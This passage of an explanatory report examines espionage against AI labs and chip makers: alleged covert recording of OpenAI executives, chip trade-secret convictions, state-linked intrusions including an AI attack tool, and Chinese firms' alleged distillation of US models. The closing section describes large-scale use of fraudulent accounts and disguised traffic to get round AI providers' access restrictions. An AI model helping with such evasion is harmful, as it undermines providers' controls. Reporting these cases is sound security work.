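In August and September he was in touch with people at the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Alswaha visited San Francisco in September and joined a round table that Alfozan hosted. In its memorandum of 18 October, the government also described frequent WhatsApp messages, continuing until 5 October, between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family. The royal urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. Prosecutors said in their November filing that he had also written to a royal about joining Echelon, an AI start-up founded by Prince Khalid bin Bader al-Saud.

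Alfozan, his wife and their baby son had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him on 10 October. Metz and Mekelburg report that the Saudi consulate had booked them an earlier flight, and a Saudi naval officer then booked the one they took. Prosecutors presented these bookings as help from the Saudi state and as a reason to expect him to flee.

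His lawyers answered most of these points. The naval officer was his wife's brother-in-law. His wife had to leave by 12 October because her permission to stay was running out, and she had obtained permission to come back. Alfozan was about to start parental leave, and he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years. The electronic devices investigators found in his home measured heat and water use and monitored the cat's litter box. He also had ordinary reasons to know ministers and princes, as OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a partner in Raed Ventures, a Riyadh start-up fund where Prince Khalid is also a partner.

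### What the contacts prove

The defence says the government has produced no evidence that Alfozan acted for Saudi intelligence. His lawyers say he was only an over-curious tinkerer and deny that he had "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government.

In 2022 a jury in the same court district convicted another insider with Saudi links, former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a foreign agent. American prosecutors use that charge against people who secretly work for a foreign government. They had accused Abouammo and a colleague of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents, and he had also taken money from a Saudi official, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have not publicly identified any payment for recordings or any official who received a recording.

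The tinkerer explanation fits some of the evidence well. Someone trained by an intelligence service would probably not leave a recorder in a bag with his identity card, or ask his employer's software where visitors held their meetings. It fits less well with the transcripts, the renamed files and the photographed partnership terms, which suggest that he cared about what people were saying. But an engineer planning a move to a Saudi AI venture might want to know about OpenAI's dealings there to help his own career, much as Ding copied designs for a company he meant to run. A foreign service could also take advantage of someone like that later, even if it had never instructed him.

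Ding's espionage convictions failed because the evidence of his interest in Chinese state customers dated from months after the thefts. Timing would be less of a problem for prosecutors here, since they say Alfozan was talking to Saudi officials during the same weeks he was recording. They would still have to show that he made the recordings for those officials' benefit, and frequent contact does not establish that.

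At the November hearing Parker said investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, although a week earlier the prosecution had said it knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets. Both statements can be true, because having such material on a computer is not in itself theft. Investigators may also have learned more in the meantime.

### If the allegations are true

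If everything prosecutors have described is true, Alfozan obtained several weeks of conversations among people who decide what OpenAI does, without touching the files the company guards most closely. Permissions and download logs control what an employee can open or copy on a computer, but they don't protect what executives say aloud in a room. OpenAI's finding about weights and source code could therefore be correct even if its leaders' plans were exposed.

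Alfozan also allegedly used OpenAI's own AI tools to find out which rooms outside partners used and who was coming. A series of calendar entries for meetings with one ministry suggests a negotiation, even to someone who hears none of it. Companies need staff to be able to book rooms and find colleagues, but they could hide the names of visitors and the subjects of executive meetings from most employees. This matters more now that AI assistants can search a company's messages and calendars and answer in seconds a question that once meant asking several colleagues.

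Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in its meetings. Limiting a secret to a few executives therefore protects it less than their small number suggests. Anyone who can get into the room when it is empty might be able to record what they say there later. That includes cleaners, the people who repair the television, and engineers from other teams who work nearby but would never see a secret plan in writing.

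OpenAI found this recorder within about two days, but if prosecutors are right about the earlier recordings, Alfozan had been listening for about three weeks before anyone noticed. Google took far longer, 19 months, to discover Ding's uploads. One reason for the difference may be that a hidden device is a physical object that staff can stumble on or search for. Removing it prevents further listening but does not recover what a listener has already heard.

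What a rival could learn in three weeks would depend on what was said in the meetings. One candid discussion might reveal that a plan existed, and perhaps what it involved, but a listener would have to keep recording to follow its timing. Prosecutors say the recorded meetings concerned OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, among other things, and they have not claimed that any concerned a plan to use AI against another state. Executives with such a plan might also discuss it somewhere more secure.

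Saudi Arabia is also an unusual suspect if the worry is a race between rival developers, because it negotiates with OpenAI as a partner and its officials visit the company's offices by invitation. A partner government might want to know what price OpenAI would accept, what it had promised other countries or whether it intended to keep its best systems at home. Using stolen plans this way is less dramatic than sabotage, but it would still give one side of a negotiation the other's private thinking.

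Partners are also harder to guard against than declared rivals. Staff training that warns about approaches from China might not lead anyone to question a colleague who organises events with a customer's minister, and treating every such friendship as suspicious would be unfair to employees and bad for business. A state with good relations with both Washington and Beijing could also trade a secret it had obtained, and OpenAI and the American government might never find out. Prosecutors have not alleged that anything of the kind happened here.

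## Thefts from chip makers that reached the courts

Prosecutors brought cases over stolen chip technology years before anyone accused an engineer of recording OpenAI's executives. Courts in the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have ruled in four of the best-known cases, and a fifth has yet to be tried in an American court. Almost everything at issue concerned how to design or make a chip, and none of the charges concerned company leaders' plans. The cases are still indirectly relevant to whether a lab's plans could stay secret, because they show how long insiders can go unnoticed and how often prosecutors can connect a theft to a government.

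### What a stolen recipe is worth

A factory makes chips by adding, patterning and removing very thin layers of material on a silicon disc called a wafer. A process recipe lists the steps in order and the settings for each, such as temperature, gas mixture and duration. The recipe leaked in one of the Samsung memory chip cases had more than 600 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. Engineers find the settings by running wafers, counting the chips that fail, adjusting and trying again. Anyone can buy a finished chip and cut it open to see its structure, but most of the settings can't be worked out from it.

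The industry names each process generation by a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Manufacturers keep a process running for years after its successor arrives, because the factory cost so much to build. A company struggling to make 20-nanometre memory would also gain a great deal from an 18-nanometre recipe, even if the owner had moved on to a better process.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

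Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, lost secrets through former employees of its Taiwanese subsidiary. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer, hired three of them. UMC had made logic chips designed by other companies, but it had never made DRAM, the main working memory in computers. It made Stephen Chen, one of the three, a senior vice president and put him in charge of negotiating a deal to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Chen recruited the other two, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought Micron's confidential information with them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. Edaily reports that one employee downloaded about 900 confidential documents just before resigning from Micron.

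UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two laptops that did not connect to UMC's network, so staff could keep using the files without the department noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules, the limits a chip's layout must stay within. When Taiwanese authorities searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua the same month.

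UMC admitted all this, but its admissions do not include the dates of the copying, so how long it went undetected is unclear. Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in December 2017, according to Yicai, and an American grand jury indicted both companies and the three men in September 2018.

On 28 October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret and accepted a $60 million fine. In return, as UMC (2020) noted in its statement, prosecutors dropped the other charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Jeffrey Rosen, then deputy attorney general, still described the theft as a way for China to become self-sufficient in memory chips without paying for the research, but the charge UMC admitted did not require prosecutors to prove that aim.

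Jinhua went to trial with UMC helping the prosecution. On 27 February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, sitting without a jury, found Jinhua not guilty. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Micron and Jinhua had agreed two months earlier to drop all claims against each other.

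The two outcomes are compatible. UMC's plea established that UMC held stolen files, but not that its customer received them or knew about them. Chen's move to Jinhua looks suspicious, but he could have taken the job without his new employer knowing how UMC had done its work. Neither outcome settled the charges against Chen, Ho and Wang, whom the Justice Department said in 2020 it would continue to prosecute.

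The Chinese state owned Jinhua, so prosecutors did not have to infer a benefit to the government from a founder's presentations, as they did against Ding. Jinhua stood to gain from technology that UMC was developing with stolen data, but prosecutors failed to prove that it took part in the theft, and no court has found that it did.

### Dutch chip files passed to Russia

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers, and NXP, also Dutch, makes chips. A Russian engineer who worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024 copied data from both companies' servers for more than four years and shared information with a Russian citizen for 18 months, according to The New Times' *In the Netherlands, an employee of engineering companies was sentenced* (2025). The Dutch press calls him German A. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over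 tech espionage* reports that prosecutors accused him of explaining how to configure chip production lines. He denied the charges.

On 10 July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian man to three years in prison, and he may not enter the Netherlands for 20 years after serving the sentence. AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025) reports that the court convicted him of breaking European sanctions against Russia and embezzling trade secrets. NL Times' *Court sentences Russian man to 3 years in prison* also lists a conviction for computer trespass.

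Accounts of the Russian state's role differ. The Moscow Times (2025) describes the recipient as Russian intelligence and relays Bloomberg's report that prosecutors said he was expected to hand a USB drive and a hard disk to an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service, in Moscow. Associated Press (2025) describes the conviction more narrowly, as one for sharing information with "a person in Russia", and adds that the judges acquitted him of some counts, including that he received payment. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, likewise refers to help for individuals in Russia. The FSB connection is therefore best treated as the prosecution's allegation.

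Prosecutors did not have to prove that connection to win a conviction, because the sanctions restrict supplying certain technology and technical help to Russia, whoever receives it. The judges wrote that sharing such information could strengthen Russia's military and strategic capabilities and so affect Ukraine. Under section 1831, an American prosecutor would have had to prove more. The Dutch conviction is stronger evidence that the information reached Russia than that the Russian state had asked for it.

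If neither company noticed sooner, detection took more than four years, over twice as long as Google took to discover Ding's uploads. The age of the earliest files may not have mattered much to the recipient, since a country that Western suppliers have cut off can probably use instructions for an older production line that it would otherwise have to work out alone.

### Samsung's memory process and CXMT

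South Korean courts have convicted several people of taking Samsung's DRAM process to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chip maker. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced one of them, a former Samsung manager whom the Korean press identifies as Kim, to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won, about $139,000, for leaking 18-nanometre technology (DIGITIMES, *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*). On 23 July 2025 the Seoul High Court cut the term to six years because he had cooperated with prosecutors, but kept the fine (Financial News, 2025).

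The same district court sentenced a former Samsung researcher, Jeon, to seven years in prison on 22 April 2026. It ruled that he had conspired in the leak and that the data was a "national core technology", a category with special protection under South Korean law. *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (Lee, 2026) names Kim as Jeon's alleged partner and dates Jeon's indictment to May 2025. Jeon allegedly received 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) from CXMT over six years, including a signing incentive and share options, according to Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison*. Tom's Hardware describes the process he leaked as 10-nanometre, but the industry often counts 18-nanometre memory in a "10-nanometre class", so the two men may have taken parts of the same recipe.

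Prosecutors estimated that an earlier group's leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. That estimate depends on a guess about how well CXMT would have competed without the data, and prosecutors have reason to make the harm look large. More important for AI, Reuters reports that authorities said the leak over which they indicted Jeon and nine others helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

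The effect of the stolen recipe is hard to separate from that of the people who came with it. The accused in the earlier group held key research posts at CXMT, where they could also use what they legitimately knew from years at Samsung. An experienced engineer can recognise a bad wafer or a faulty machine without any document. Even a complete recipe may be of limited use to a factory without such people, which helps explain why CXMT would pay for engineers as well as files.

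The verdicts establish little about whether the Chinese government was involved. The recipient was a company, and the offence depended on the importance of the technology, so the judges did not need to determine whether any official took part. China's government openly wants a domestic memory industry and benefits when CXMT succeeds, but it would benefit in the same way if CXMT had paid for the secrets purely to make money. It is unclear how long the scheme went undetected, although the alleged payments spanned six years.

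### TSMC's 2-nanometre process and a Japanese supplier

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and others. In the summer of 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people over data on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The suspected beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that sells chip-making machines to TSMC, although Fortune (2025) notes that organisations with ties to China have regularly targeted Taiwanese companies' technology.

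The central figure, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. IMPO's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years* reports that, according to the judge, he used his relationships with former colleagues to access TSMC's secrets, then photographed, copied and passed on the material. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC, according to Tuoi Tre News. Chip makers choose the machines for each manufacturing step by testing how well they perform, so a supplier that knew the exact requirements could adjust its machine before the test.

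On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison. Three other TSMC engineers received six, three and two years, according to Taiwan News. A Tokyo Electron employee received ten months, suspended for three years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended for three years. The company's offence was failing to supervise its staff, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak* (2026). Monica Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (2026) reports Tokyo Electron's position that no confidential data leaked.

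TSMC's monitoring systems detected suspicious access to data in July 2025, according to Parameter, a less established source than the others on this case. If that is right, arrests followed within weeks of detection. It is unclear how long the access had gone on before July.

The court convicted Chen Li-ming under Taiwan's National Security Act and gave him a longer sentence than any in the Dutch or South Korean cases, although no one accused him of helping a hostile government. Taiwan treats the technology as vital to its security, so the offence depends more on what a thief took than on which country gained. Treating every national-security conviction as state espionage would therefore misclassify this case.

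The theft looked much like state espionage. Chen Li-ming, a former insider, kept in touch with colleagues, who gave him access, and he took photographs. From those actions alone, an investigator could easily have guessed that the customer was in China. Chen's job and the data's commercial use pointed to a Japanese supplier. Those clues might have been missing if he had been passing on TSMC executives' plans, since a competitor, a supplier and a foreign ministry could all use that information.

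### Phone processor files and a trip to Iran

The newest American case involves three engineers who lived together in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. All were born in Iran, and Samaneh is now an American citizen. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted them on 14 counts of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction. Khosravi has pleaded not guilty. The secrets concern processors for phones and other personal devices, mostly their security and cryptography, rather than the AI data-centre chips in Ding's case. One category of the secrets includes training material describing a component that speeds up machine learning.

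The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) dates the first uploads to August 2021. By July 2023 Samaneh Ghandali, then a Google hardware engineer, had allegedly sent more than 300 files to a foreign messaging service, in channels named after the three defendants. Her sister allegedly sent more than 35 others during a three-month internship in 2022. Google's systems detected Samaneh's uploads in July 2023, almost two years after they allegedly began, and the company fired her that September.

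Google had an earlier chance to find out in June 2022, when its systems detected Soroor copying files to a USB drive. She signed a statement that she had deleted everything and passed nothing on. According to prosecutors, the files she had sent to the messaging service were still in channels the others could open, and Samaneh was using them again the following month. Ding's case was similar, including the signed assurance, and the alleged scheme overlapped with his for almost a year.

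After Samaneh lost her access, she photographed her husband Khosravi's work screen with her phone over several months, according to prosecutors. He worked for a company they call Company 2. Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* notes that the company's Snapdragon chips are a Qualcomm brand. Photographing a screen involves no file transfer for the company's software to flag, and it works equally well on chip specifications and slides about a company's plans.

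Samaneh allegedly took about 24 such photographs on 6 December 2023, the night before she and Khosravi flew to Iran. While they were there, someone opened at least 19 of them on her laptop, and Khosravi downloaded or opened other Company 2 material. The FBI searched the family's home in March 2024. Samaneh started a new job in May 2024 as a security researcher at a microprocessor maker, and Khosravi kept his job until August 2025. The indictment does not indicate that her new employer knew about the investigation.

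The charges announced in the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* are narrower than its headline, which describes a transfer of confidential data to Iran. The counts that cover the trip concern Company 2's secrets, while the Google counts concern uploads to the messaging service and copies on the defendants' computers. Prosecutors have not named any Iranian official, agency or company as a recipient, and they did not charge economic espionage.

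Prosecutors note that Khosravi had been a lieutenant in Iran's army, but Iran conscripts men, so military service there is ordinary. They also say that he and Soroor kept Google files on their own employers' laptops, which suggests an interest in using the material at work at least as much as in sending it abroad. Taking chip secrets to a sanctioned country is serious in itself because the owner cannot know who sees them there, but opening a file in Tehran does not by itself show that anyone gave it to the state. Khosravi entered his plea in March 2026, and all three defendants are free on bond awaiting trial.

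### Why a plan is a different thing to steal

A stolen chipmaking recipe still works if its owner stops using it, and a rival can test it by running wafers. A stolen plan may be out of date within a month, and the rival may have no way to check it until the owner acts.

Detecting a theft quickly matters more when the secret is a plan than when it is technical knowledge. Micron could sue UMC, but it could not take back what UMC had learned about making memory chips. A company that learns its plan has leaked can change the date, the target or the people involved, which makes the stolen version misleading, though it cannot so easily undo a rival's knowledge that such a plan exists.

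A chip thief who goes undetected for four years accumulates files, many of which stay useful. A source among a company's leaders who went unnoticed that long would see each new version of the company's plan, so changing the plan often would protect it only until the source's next report. The chip cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they mostly involved engineers with access to technical documents.

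Using a stolen recipe also tends to expose the theft. The recipient needs a factory, machines and people who know the process, so it hires from the victim. Stephen Chen went on to run Jinhua, several former Samsung staff took research posts at CXMT, and Chen Li-ming worked for the company that wanted TSMC's data. Investigators can ask why those people moved and what they took with them. A government that learns a company's plans does not need to hire its informant, build anything or sell a product. It may just bring its own programme forward by a few months, which it might have done anyway.

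None of the convictions in the four decided cases required proof that a government had ordered the theft. The strongest link to a state was a conviction for sharing technology with someone in Russia, and the weakest was a Japanese company's hope of selling more machines. Sentences were not consistently harsher where the link was stronger.

| Case | What the thief took | By whom, and for whom | Detection lag | Outcome and latest known stage | Link to a state |
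|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | DRAM designs and process data; about 900 documents in one download | Former Micron staff, for UMC, which was developing DRAM for Jinhua | Unclear | UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid $60 million; a judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 | State-owned company would have benefited, but prosecutors did not prove it took part |
| ASML and NXP | Technical files on chip production | A Russian engineer, for a person in Russia | Possibly more than four years | Three years in prison, July 2025 | Court found sharing with Russia; FSB role alleged by prosecutors |
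| Samsung and CXMT | DRAM process recipe, more than 600 steps | Former Samsung staff, for CXMT | Unclear; alleged payments lasted six years | Kim: six years on appeal, July 2025; Jeon: seven years, April 2026 | Company buyer; verdicts did not depend on a government's role |
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | Data on the 2-nanometre process | A former TSMC engineer and ex-colleagues, to win orders for Tokyo Electron | Start unclear; arrests within weeks of the reported alert | Prison terms of up to ten years and a suspended company fine, April 2026 | None alleged; commercial motive |
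| Google and Company 2 | Allegedly, phone processor designs and security documents | Three engineers, allegedly for themselves or others not named | Almost two years at Google | Indictment in February 2026; one not-guilty plea, trial pending | Files allegedly opened in Iran; no Iranian recipient named |

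## Network intrusions and copying through public access

The engineers in the chip cases had access to the files through their jobs or had friends who did. A foreign intelligence service can also break into a company's network from its own territory, where its staff run almost no risk of arrest. Trials over such intrusions are rare, so most public knowledge of them comes from the victims, the security firms they hire and unnamed officials. American AI developers also accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through services open to any customer, which requires no break-in.

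### The breach of OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people who knew about it. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints that article.

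Executives told the staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, so OpenAI must have discovered it within about four months of its start. According to the two sources, the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state. They did not inform the FBI.

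The reason for staying silent would also apply to a theft of the leaders' own plans, since that would leave customers' data untouched too. OpenAI reached its view of the culprit without help from the agency best placed to test it, and a company may not know about a hacker's ties to a government. Even if the executives were right, that is only partly reassuring, because an intelligence service has more staff, money and patience than a lone hacker and could presumably have read the same forum.

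Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

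The stolen material was closest to algorithmic secrets. Researchers who discuss their latest work may also mention which project is going well and what they hope to try next, and a careful reader could infer some of the company's research priorities from these comments. But executives are unlikely to discuss a plan they want to hide on a forum open to staff.

### Phishing by a suspected Chinese group

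In May 2024 someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem emailed a few OpenAI employees. Opening the attachment would have displayed a list of plausible error messages while installing software that let the sender control the computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the group the company held responsible, reports that an outside source alerted the company. OpenAI then contacted the employees and found that its security controls had stopped the emails before they reached work accounts. The sender had also written to personal accounts, which OpenAI does not control, and the company did not report separately on what happened there.

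The security company Proofpoint analysed the same campaign. Its *Security Brief* reports fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation that it does not name. The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI, because OpenAI's account includes a copy of the email that Proofpoint supplied, and both companies describe the same attachment. The sender wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel", which suggests more interest in the technology than in the executives' plans.

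Proofpoint linked the emails to China because the malicious software was a modified version of an old program that Chinese-speaking hackers often use, and because the group's earlier campaigns contained traces of Chinese. It had no further intelligence to strengthen that link and could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence, but it thought the sender probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It also pointed to a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 that Washington was moving to limit Chinese access to such systems. Proofpoint first saw the attachment the same day, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the emails, though the sender may have expected the restrictions.

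OpenAI relied partly on an assessment by a "credible source" that it did not identify. It also found and banned ChatGPT accounts that shared servers with the phishing campaign. Their users had asked for help with software vulnerabilities, variations on a job recruitment message and themes that would interest government employees. China's government has repeatedly denied that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks, as Fiegerman notes in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024).

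Later warnings are more general. The security firm CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). In December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still vulnerable to state-backed hackers, citing security reviews that Anthropic attributed to RAND. Neither claim shows that anyone broke into a frontier lab in 2025 or 2026, though a lab's silence would not rule out a break-in, given how OpenAI handled its 2023 breach.

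### Years inside chip companies

Hackers had access to the internal network of NXP, the Dutch chip maker, from October 2017 to early 2020. Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, reports that they got in with employees' login details leaked from other websites. They returned every few weeks, sought chip designs and employees' email, and copied material out through ordinary cloud storage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in its record of state-linked cyber operations, also lists monitoring of employee communications.

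Investigators from the Dutch security firm Fox-IT discovered the NXP intrusion while examining a similar attack on the airline Transavia, when they noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses, according to Paul van Gerven of the trade magazine Bits&Chips. By then the hackers had been in NXP's network for more than two years, longer than the 19 months Google took to discover Ding's uploads, and they might have stayed longer if they had not also attacked Transavia.

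NRC published its account in November 2023, more than three years after the discovery. NXP had mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it did not expect a material effect on its business. The company confirmed that the hackers had taken intellectual property but did not confirm which designs. Investors mostly need to know about financial damage, and a theft of plans that harmed a country but not the company's sales might look immaterial by that standard.

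Researchers call the group Chimera. It also attacked chip firms in Taiwan, where the security company CyCraft investigated several cases in 2018 and 2019 and examined more than 30,000 computers. CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report*, published in 2020, describes two of them in detail. (APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the security industry's term for a skilled group that stays in a network for a long time.)

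One firm already paid CyCraft to watch its network, and the malicious activity there lasted two days in December 2019 and affected 15 computers and six user accounts. The other firm noticed something odd while upgrading its network, and CyCraft found that the attack had run for more than 13 months, from 7 October 2018 to 18 November 2019. Because so much time had passed, the investigators could not determine how the hackers first got in. The comparison suggests that monitoring helps firms detect intrusions sooner, but it involves only two firms, and CyCraft sells monitoring.

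Judging by the file names, the hackers seem to have taken chip documents, software kits and source code from the second firm. CyCraft's partial list includes a project folder called "Roadmap". A chip maker's roadmap normally sets out which products it intends to build and when, so the folder may have come closer to showing strategic intentions than anything else taken in these chip thefts, but it may equally have held one team's schedule.

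### How investigators decide who did it

Investigators have to work out whether several intrusions came from one group, where its members are, and whether a government directs them. The published evidence about Chimera mostly concerns the first question. In a series of cases between October 2019 and April 2020, Fox-IT and the British firm NCC Group found that the intruders' servers and abilities clearly overlapped. They had "moderate confidence" that a single group was responsible, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*. The firms had seen the group stay undetected for up to three years.

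CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* compares those findings with the Taiwanese cases. Of 67 techniques, 42 matched, and the hackers in both sets of cases used the same modified archiving program and hid their traffic in well-known cloud services. CyCraft concluded with high confidence that the same group was responsible for both. Techniques are better evidence than software, because hackers can replace a tool more easily than they can change how they work. CyCraft also warned that groups linked to China share tools and methods, and possibly people, so even a good match can point to the wrong group.

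The evidence of the group's location is weaker. CyCraft placed the hackers in the UTC+8 time zone, but China shares that zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia. In its 2020 report, CyCraft said only that it suspected a China-based group, because the methods resembled those of earlier attacks. It also said a competitor might have been behind the thefts.

The choice of victims adds some support for a state's involvement. Transavia lost passengers' passport data, which would be of little use to a chip company but could help an intelligence service follow people's movements. However, a contractor that steals for several customers might want both passport data and chip data. The Council on Foreign Relations lists China as the suspected sponsor, and the evidence doesn't justify a firmer claim. Investigators named none of the thieves, so their identity is less certain than in Ding's case,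 though the likely beneficiary is easier to guess.

### Breaches at American agencies

A company that shared its plans with the American government would also depend on the government's networks to keep them secret. On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had breached a system that American spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence, such as news, satellite pictures and data bought from private brokers. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes a person familiar with the breach who said it did not involve classified networks or information. KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* reported that it was not yet clear who was responsible.

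On 4 December the Times reported that American officials were now quite confident that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The officials also suspected Chinese hackers of breaking into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a national law-enforcement database, and into systems at the Agriculture Department. The hackers had probably used Artex, an AI tool that automates much of an attack and lets users target several organisations in quick succession.

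The hackers' use of Artex does little to identify them, because the program is open-source. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend their networks, and hackers adapted it, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 copies of its control panel exposed on the internet. In an alert about Artex on 13 November, the FBI neither linked it to the government breaches nor blamed China for them, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Microsoft had seen a China-aligned group use the tool against hundreds of organisations, but that does not establish that the same group entered the agencies' systems. The officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but the public has only their anonymous judgement, reported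 by a newspaper.

Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the accusations "politically motivated disinformation". President Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and adding that he thought America did it better. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

A lab that wanted to use a lead in AI decisively would probably need officials' consent and perhaps their help, so the government would hold part of its plan. If officials kept that part on classified networks, the reported breaches would not have exposed it. But even a closely guarded plan tends to leave traces in ordinary systems, because officials book travel and meeting rooms, and departments ask for money and people, often before anyone has decided how secret the work should be.

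Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, told Starks that the CIA's open-source system is valuable to an adversary because it shows what the agencies do with it. Analysts' searches reveal American priorities and blind spots even though the material they search is public. If the analysts suddenly began collecting satellite pictures of every large Chinese data centre, a Chinese reader of their searches could conclude that Washington wanted to know where China trains its AI models. The reader might suspect a plan to disable the data centres, but the searches would also fit preparations for an arms-control agreement or a routine study of China's computing power.

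A company that shares a plan with the government also exposes it to intelligence services that already specialise in government networks. Chinese intelligence has spent considerable resources over the past 15 years on breaking into those networks for secrets about national security and foreign policy, according to the Times report relayed by Hindustan Times. Hackers can also get in through the agencies' suppliers. In 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about how Chinese hackers had used his company's systems in a wide-ranging attack on federal networks. Such a breach would not appear in the logs of the company that shared the plan, and officials might not know about it or might not be free to mention it.

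Government involvement could also make a plan safer, because classified networks and guarded rooms protect conversations better than a conference room where an engineer can hide a recorder behind the television. The company would gain that protection only if its executives stopped discussing the plan everywhere else.

### Distillation

In distillation, one AI model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains the student until it gives similar ones. In another method, the teacher grades the student's answers and the developer trains the student to earn higher grades. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. American labs object when competitors use false accounts to distill the labs' models in violation of their terms of service.

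The accusations became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favor of sanctions, compiles what the labs disclosed in February 2026.

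Anthropic accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, Moonshot on reasoning and the use of software tools, and MiniMax on programming tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. The accounts came from commercial services that resell access. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

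In the same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had disguised their traffic to get around its access restrictions. Google reported that similar attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models had become more frequent over the previous year.

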